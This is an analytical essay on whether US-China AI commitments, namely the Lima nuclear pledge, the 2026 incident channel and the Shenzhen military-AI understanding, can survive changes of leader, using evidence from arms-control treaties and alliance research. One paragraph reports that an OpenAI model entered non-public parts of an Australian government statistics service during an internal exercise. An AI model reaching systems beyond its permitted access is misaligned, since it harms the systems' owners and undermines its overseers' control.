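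*AI 2027* is better at avoiding the other common errors. Its Chinese leader distrusts software companies at first, then changes his mind in 2026 and orders a huge AI effort, so policy reverses without a change of leader. In the version where the United States slows down, the vice-president wins the 2028 election, and power passes to someone from the same circle.

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats the leader as almost irrelevant. It predicts that the American government will have some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, because no government would leave a technology so important for national security to a start-up. Aschenbrenner wrote five months before a presidential election, but his argument didn't depend on who won. In terms of the formula, his argument implies that P(change if exit) and P(change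 if no exit) are equally high, so a change of leader doesn't affect the forecast.

Events have partly supported him, since even Trump's government, which had favoured light regulation, was restricting new models by June 2026. But it has not taken over the companies' research. Forecasters may be able to predict that the government will get involved from the pressure any president would face, but how it gets involved still depends on who is in office. A scenario writer could allow for this by writing the crucial decision twice, once with the current president and once with a plausible successor, and checking whether the ending changes.

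## Can an AI agreement between rivals outlast the leaders who made it?

An agreement between two governments lasts only while both keep it, so a change of leader on either side can end it. Donald Trump is due to leave office in January 2029, and anything he and Xi Jinping agreed about AI in 2026 must then survive at least one new president. Agreements about AI are too recent to show how often they survive a change of leader, but military alliances, sanctions and nuclear arms control provide useful evidence.

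### When new leaders break old promises

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that states honoured about three-quarters of their alliance commitments when a war triggered them. To learn why other commitments fail, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined military alliances between 1919 and 1989, recording when a member violated an alliance's terms and whether that member had a new leader who relied on a different support coalition. As with UN votes and sanctions, a new coalition made a violation more likely in autocracies but made little difference in democracies.

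On this evidence, a new party in the White House would not greatly endanger an agreement with China. The risk is also lower because China's next leader will almost certainly rely on the same party as Xi. But the finding applies poorly to AI agreements. A government that leaves a treaty after giving the required notice violates nothing, so Leeds and colleagues would not count this as a broken promise. The political commitments that Trump and Xi have made don't even require notice. Congress has also had no part in the AI agreements with China, so it would do little to slow a new president who wanted to drop them.

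In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argue that a state can respond to a broken promise by refusing to cooperate with the leader who cheated, then make a fresh start with the successor. Suppose cheating gains a country 5 points once, and the country loses 2 points for every year its partner refuses to cooperate. If the leader has six years left in office, cheating loses the country 12 points, which outweighs the gain. With only two years left, the loss is 4 points, so the country ends up 1 point ahead.

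Voters can change this calculation. If they would lose 1 point by replacing the leader and 12 by keeping him, they will replace him, so a leader who wants to stay in office will keep the promise. A personalist ruler is hard to remove, so he lacks that reason to keep it, and if he breaks it, relations stay bad until he dies or loses power. An American president in his last term also has no election to fear, although his party does.

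The theory predicts that a change of leader will repair relations with autocracies more than with democracies. *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions* (McGillivray and Stam, 2004) tested this on 47 cases of economic sanctions. A change of leader in a non-democratic state affected how long sanctions lasted, but a change in a democracy did not. McGillivray and Smith similarly found that a new leader disrupted trade more in autocracies. Neither result proves that governments were punishing individuals, because an autocrat's fall often also brings a new policy, which is a good reason to lift sanctions.

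The strategy also requires finding out who cheated while that person is still in office. The Soviet germ-weapons programme expanded under Leonid Brezhnev but began to come to light only seven years after his death. A secret AI project would be at least as easy to hide, because it doesn't require a factory built only for weapons.

### Four agreements and how they ended

Rivals have a longer record of agreements on arms control than on AI. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. The Iran nuclear deal restricted Iran's production of nuclear material in return for sanctions relief.

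| Agreement | Made under | Time in effect | Changes of leader, signing to end | US Senate vote | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nixon and Brezhnev, 1972 | 29.7 years | 6 in Washington, 5 in Moscow | 88 to 2 | George W. Bush withdrew (2002) |
| INF Treaty | Reagan and Gorbachev, 1987 | 31.2 years | 5 in Washington, 4 in Moscow | 93 to 5 | Trump withdrew (2019) after Russian violations |
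| New START | Obama and Medvedev, 2010 | 15 years | 3 in Washington, 1 in Moscow | 71 to 26 | Expired (February 2026) |
| Iran deal | Obama and Khamenei, 2015 | 2.3 years | 1 in Washington, none in Tehran | Never approved | Trump withdrew (2018) |

The table contains 25 changes of leader, and the new leader later ended the agreement in only three cases. That is encouraging, but Trump's election in 2016 counts three times because three of the agreements were in effect then. Agreements were also at risk from leaders already in office. Vladimir Putin extended New START in 2021 but suspended Russia's participation in 2023, eleven years after he had returned to the presidency.

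Legal form gave the treaties little protection from a president who wanted to leave. Bush left the ABM treaty and Trump left the INF treaty, both without asking Congress, and the required six months' notice only delayed their exit. The three treaties did last far longer than the Iran deal, which was a political commitment. In March 2015, before that deal was complete, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen".

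A treaty needs 67 of the Senate's 100 votes, so only an agreement with broad support becomes one. Treaties may last because of that support rather than their legal force. The SALT II treaty, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, helps to separate the two explanations. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in 1979, but the Senate never approved it, so it had no legal force. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it and called it fatally flawed, yet his government kept to its main limits until 1986, because without them the Soviet Union could have added warheads faster than the United States could.

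Verification explains even less well why some agreements lasted and others didn't. Both sides checked compliance with the ABM Treaty mainly by satellite, and it lasted almost thirty years. International inspectors had exceptional access to Iran's nuclear sites and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's main limits, but Trump withdrew because he objected to its terms. Inspections can reassure a leader who wants to keep an agreement, but they don't stop a leader who thinks it is a bad deal from leaving.

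Continuing interest fits the four cases best. By 2001 Bush's officials worried more about missiles from North Korea and Iran than from Russia, so they saw a ban on missile defences as a handicap. By 2018 Russia had deployed a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited, and China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. This explanation can become circular, since an analyst can always say that an agreement ended because somebody lost interest. SALT II is the strongest evidence for it, because Reagan kept to the treaty's limits for years despite his stated opposition to it.

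Interests also depend on who judges them. Al Gore wanted to amend the ABM Treaty to allow limited defences, so the treaty might have lasted longer if he had won in 2000. Hillary Clinton had promised to keep the Iran deal, and nearly all of Trump's Republican rivals had promised to abandon or replace it. The 2016 election therefore ended the deal, but much of that effect came from the Republican coalition. Trump himself mostly affected the timing. He kept the deal for over a year on the advice of his senior officials, then left it after replacing two of them.

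New START was set to end even if no leader opposed it, because its text allowed only one extension, of up to five years. Joe Biden and Putin agreed to that extension two days before the treaty was due to expire. When it ran out in February 2026, Trump and Putin had no replacement. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) reports that their three-way talks with Xi in Shenzhen that November produced general language on nuclear risks but no detailed agreement.

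The most hopeful precedent for AI is more modest than these. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. John F. Kennedy was killed that November and Nikita Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, but their successors kept the hotline and used it during the 1967 Middle East war. The agreement didn't require either side to give up a weapon, and both benefited from being able to reach the other.

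### From Lima to Washington

American and Chinese leaders have now made three sets of commitments on AI, one under Biden and two under Trump.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words, which made it harder for either to deny it later. The commitment included no inspections, deadline or committee, and Biden left office nine weeks later.

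Trump's government does not seem to have renounced the Lima commitment. Its 2025 vote against the United Nations resolution on nuclear command systems is weak evidence that its policy has changed, because Britain and France also voted against it, and both had joined the United States in 2022 in promising to keep humans in control. The commitment has probably survived because no president is tempted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and human control would be just as secure without the statement.

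Biden's other AI project with China did not outlast his presidency. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not meet again before he left office. The next talks came more than two years later, in New York on 20 September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the teams of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI while the two men were there for trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) counts this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The Treasury now led the American side, which diplomats and White House staff had led in Geneva.

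At the New York meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and an agreement to create such a system.

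Their published texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) on ChinaTechNews, differ in small but telling ways:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
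| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text still used "artificial intelligence". The difference matters little while everyone knows that both terms mean the same thing, but a later American government could drop Trump's term, or argue that an incident with an ordinary AI system falls outside a channel for "super intelligence".

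Neither text limits what the two countries may build. The dialogue covers model testing and communication about incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

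### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, for about an hour, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He put the commitment in three ways, all of which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

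1. Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.
2. The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
3. Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are different promises. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target in the last seconds of its flight, so it would rule out weapons that several armies already use. The third version applies only to the start of a large operation, so once a general had approved the operation, machines could choose every target. Hardly any government would want to do what this version forbids, so it would be easy to keep and would change very little.

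The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no military pledge. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries "should" communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It uses the word "agreed" for an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua evidently distinguished between what the two sides had decided and what Xi wanted.

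The public evidence for a joint military commitment comes from one side, though Xi may well have accepted the principle at the meeting, since his general call for human control is compatible with it. The Lima commitment covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had put it in writing. BigGo Finance also reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. That phrase appears neither in Xinhua's account nor in Bessent's reported remarks, so it is better treated as a description than as a third commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

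The status of the incident channel is also unclear. A week after the Washington summit, it was still a proposal, according to the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements in mid-November did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks mention the channel or a November session of the dialogue. By early December, there was no public sign that either side had staffed the channel.

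A recent case shows why the missing definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, the American government would have had to decide whether to warn China about an accident at a private company, and China would have had to decide whether to believe the warning. Neither government has published anything that would help with those decisions.

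### How much rests on Trump and Xi?

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If he is right, anyone who relies on the agreement should worry when he leaves office.

The leaders' personal influence is strongest in the pace of events. The two had met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December, and the channel went from proposal to announcement in five days. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate, starting in 1981. Officials can settle an agreement quickly when they know their leader wants it, and neither leader had to win over a legislature. However, in those five days the two sides settled only one sentence about a channel and two about a dialogue.

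Whether AI talks happen at all depends much less on these two men. Biden's government had already held such talks, and Kamala Harris would probably have continued them. Most Chinese leaders would also have wanted some protection against an AI accident that looked like an attack. In the formula *c* × *d*, *c* is high because a president can start or stop such talks almost freely, but *d* is small when Trump is compared with Harris. It would be larger if he were compared with a Republican who distrusted any cooperation with China. The talks' warm tone and the Treasury's leading role owe more to Trump, and the dialogue's name is entirely due to him.

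Personal rule may not help countries cooperate. *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (Mattes and Rodríguez, 2014) found that single-party autocracies cooperated with other countries more than personalist ones did. A ruler whom nobody can restrain can sign an agreement quickly, but his partners know that he can also change his mind, so they may offer him less or ask for concessions in advance.

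A better argument for leaders like Trump is that a hawk can make concessions for which a dove would be attacked. The standard example is Richard Nixon's visit to Mao's China in 1972. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* by asking Americans to judge hypothetical presidents. Hawkish presidents lost less public support for conciliatory policies than dovish ones did, because respondents took a hawk's willingness to compromise as a sign that compromise was sensible.

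*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that doves also have to make bigger concessions than hawks to win over sceptical senators on arms control. Obama, for example, promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex while seeking approval for New START. Nixon and Reagan, both known as fierce anti-communists, made the long-lived treaties in the table, while Obama made the two shorter-lived agreements. This fits the view that a hawk's agreement starts with wider support, but four cases can't establish a pattern, especially since New START had an expiry date.

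Trump may no longer have a hawk's credibility on China. Many Republicans objected to his chip sales, and analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think he gained little from the three summits while Xi strengthened his position. A successor from either party could call the AI understanding part of a bad bargain. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also see threats during Trump's presidency from new limits on chips, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington.

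For the incident channel to be working in January 2030, three things have to happen. The figures here are judgements. The two governments might have a 65 per cent chance of staffing it before Trump leaves. The next president might then have an 80 per cent chance of keeping it, since it costs little and both parties have supported talks of this kind. China might have an 85 per cent chance of keeping it too. Together these give

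0.65 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.44.

If people were already on duty at both ends, the chance would be 0.80 × 0.85, or 68 per cent. Staffing the channel therefore matters more to its future than who wins the 2028 election. The military promise is harder to forecast because three versions are in circulation, so it would be difficult to tell whether anyone had broken it.

### Giving the channel a staff

Agreements last longer when somebody's job is to run them. The Moscow hotline has operators at both ends who send test messages every hour, so each side would learn almost at once if the other stopped answering. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The centers' staff exchange notifications in fixed formats about missile launches and other events, and they stayed at work when presidents changed.

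An AI channel could copy this with few resources. It would need named offices, a list of reportable events, a standard message and regular tests. Kyle Chan, a Brookings scholar quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. The list of events would be the hardest part, because companies run most of the systems and would have to tell their governments about accidents they might prefer to hide.

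The drawbacks are mainly political. A government could use an alert to mislead its rival, or learn from the rival's alerts how its systems fail. China has also refused contacts of this kind when angry. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Having a telephone line did not help in either case. Chinese officers who have just seen investigators bring down most of their commanders may also be afraid to answer without permission from the top.

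Placing the AI talks under the trade consultations puts them in the hands of officials who meet often and whose results matter to both leaders. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks when the two countries need them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications at the September summit. A second office on the military side would make the AI talks less dependent on trade.

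### Writing it into law

Congress can protect an agreement from the next president by writing its terms into law. It did something close to this in December 2024, when Biden signed a defence act that made it American policy to require positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The law doesn't depend on Chinese consent, and a new president can't repeal it alone.

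Congress could also make withdrawal harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court, and an earlier restriction failed. Congress had required 120 days' notice before the US left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, but in 2020 Trump's government left without giving it, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional.

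Legislation is slow and gives opponents a chance to reject the whole agreement. It also risks freezing rules about a technology that changes every few months, so the law should not include the incident channel's list of events. Legislation would also work less well in China. China's legislature could pass an identical law, but the party leader controls the legislature, so the law would show his intentions without binding him much.

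### Checking without trust

Verification didn't save the Iran deal, but an agreement that limited what the two countries could build would still need it, because each would otherwise suspect the other of cheating. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors could check rules on training large AI models:

1. Governments track the specialised chips, so that inspectors know who owns them.
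2. Each chip occasionally stores a record of the model it is helping to train.
3. The developer keeps a log of the whole training run.
4. Inspectors take records from a sample of chips and check that they match the log.

If a developer hid a forbidden training run, its chips' records would not match any declared log. The scheme needs trustworthy chip hardware, access to data centres and protection for commercial secrets, and each government would fear that the other's inspectors were spies. It also covers only training. No inspector could confirm the promise that Bessent described, because a command post can within seconds switch a program from advising an officer to acting alone, without any outward trace.

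The first agreements should therefore be ones that need little verification, such as agreements to alert each other to incidents. Sending an alert also helps the sender, because a rival that hears nothing could mistake an accident for an attack. Limits on development can come later, once there are ways to verify them. However, this order postpones the commitments that would do most to slow a dangerous race.

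### Asking each new leader to repeat the promise

Some political commitments have lasted for decades because leaders kept repeating them. In 1972 the Nixon and Mao governments issued the Shanghai Communiqué, in which the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The communiqué was never a treaty, but later presidents have kept reaffirming the policy that grew out of it. Having to repeat a commitment forces a new leader to take a position early, before an accident or a dispute makes the choice harder. For instance, the next president could repeat the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons at a first meeting with China's leader.

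Each repetition also gives the other side a chance to ask for more. China presses every American president on the exact wording about Taiwan, and according to Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. If an AI commitment needed Beijing's renewed agreement every four years, Beijing could seek concessions elsewhere in return.

Leaders can easily repeat a pledge their predecessors made, so repeating it may mean little. In January 2022 Putin joined the leaders of four other nuclear powers in reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a statement Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made in 1985. Putin invaded Ukraine the next month and soon put his nuclear forces on alert.

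### Giving firms and ministries a stake

Since continuing interest best explains why agreements survive, the most promising way to protect one is to create interests that outlast the leader who signed it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did this well because large chemical companies had substitutes to sell and came to prefer strict rules for everybody. American manufacturers had asked for a law cutting a later group of refrigerants, and Trump signed it in December 2020 even though his government had been weakening other environmental rules.

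Business interests failed to protect the Iran deal. Boeing agreed in December 2016 to sell Iran 80 aircraft, worth $16.6 billion at list prices, but had delivered none when Trump withdrew from the deal and his government cancelled the licences. The benefits came too late, and few other American companies had anything to lose.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could give both sides such a stake. Companies could test a model once in a way that both governments understood. Testing offices in Washington and Beijing would gain budgets and contacts they would want to keep, and China's internet and industry ministries would have a reason to defend the dialogue under Xi's successor. Officials would need to produce something useful before January 2029 for the next US president to inherit a working arrangement rather than a plan.

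The drawbacks are that companies would try to write the tests to suit themselves, and that a method shared with a rival may help it build better models as well as safer ones. Chip sales would give China a stronger incentive, but they would tie AI safety to the part of American policy that Trump has changed most often. Bessent's decision to leave chips out of the alert proposal makes the channel less valuable to Beijing but easier for the next president to keep.
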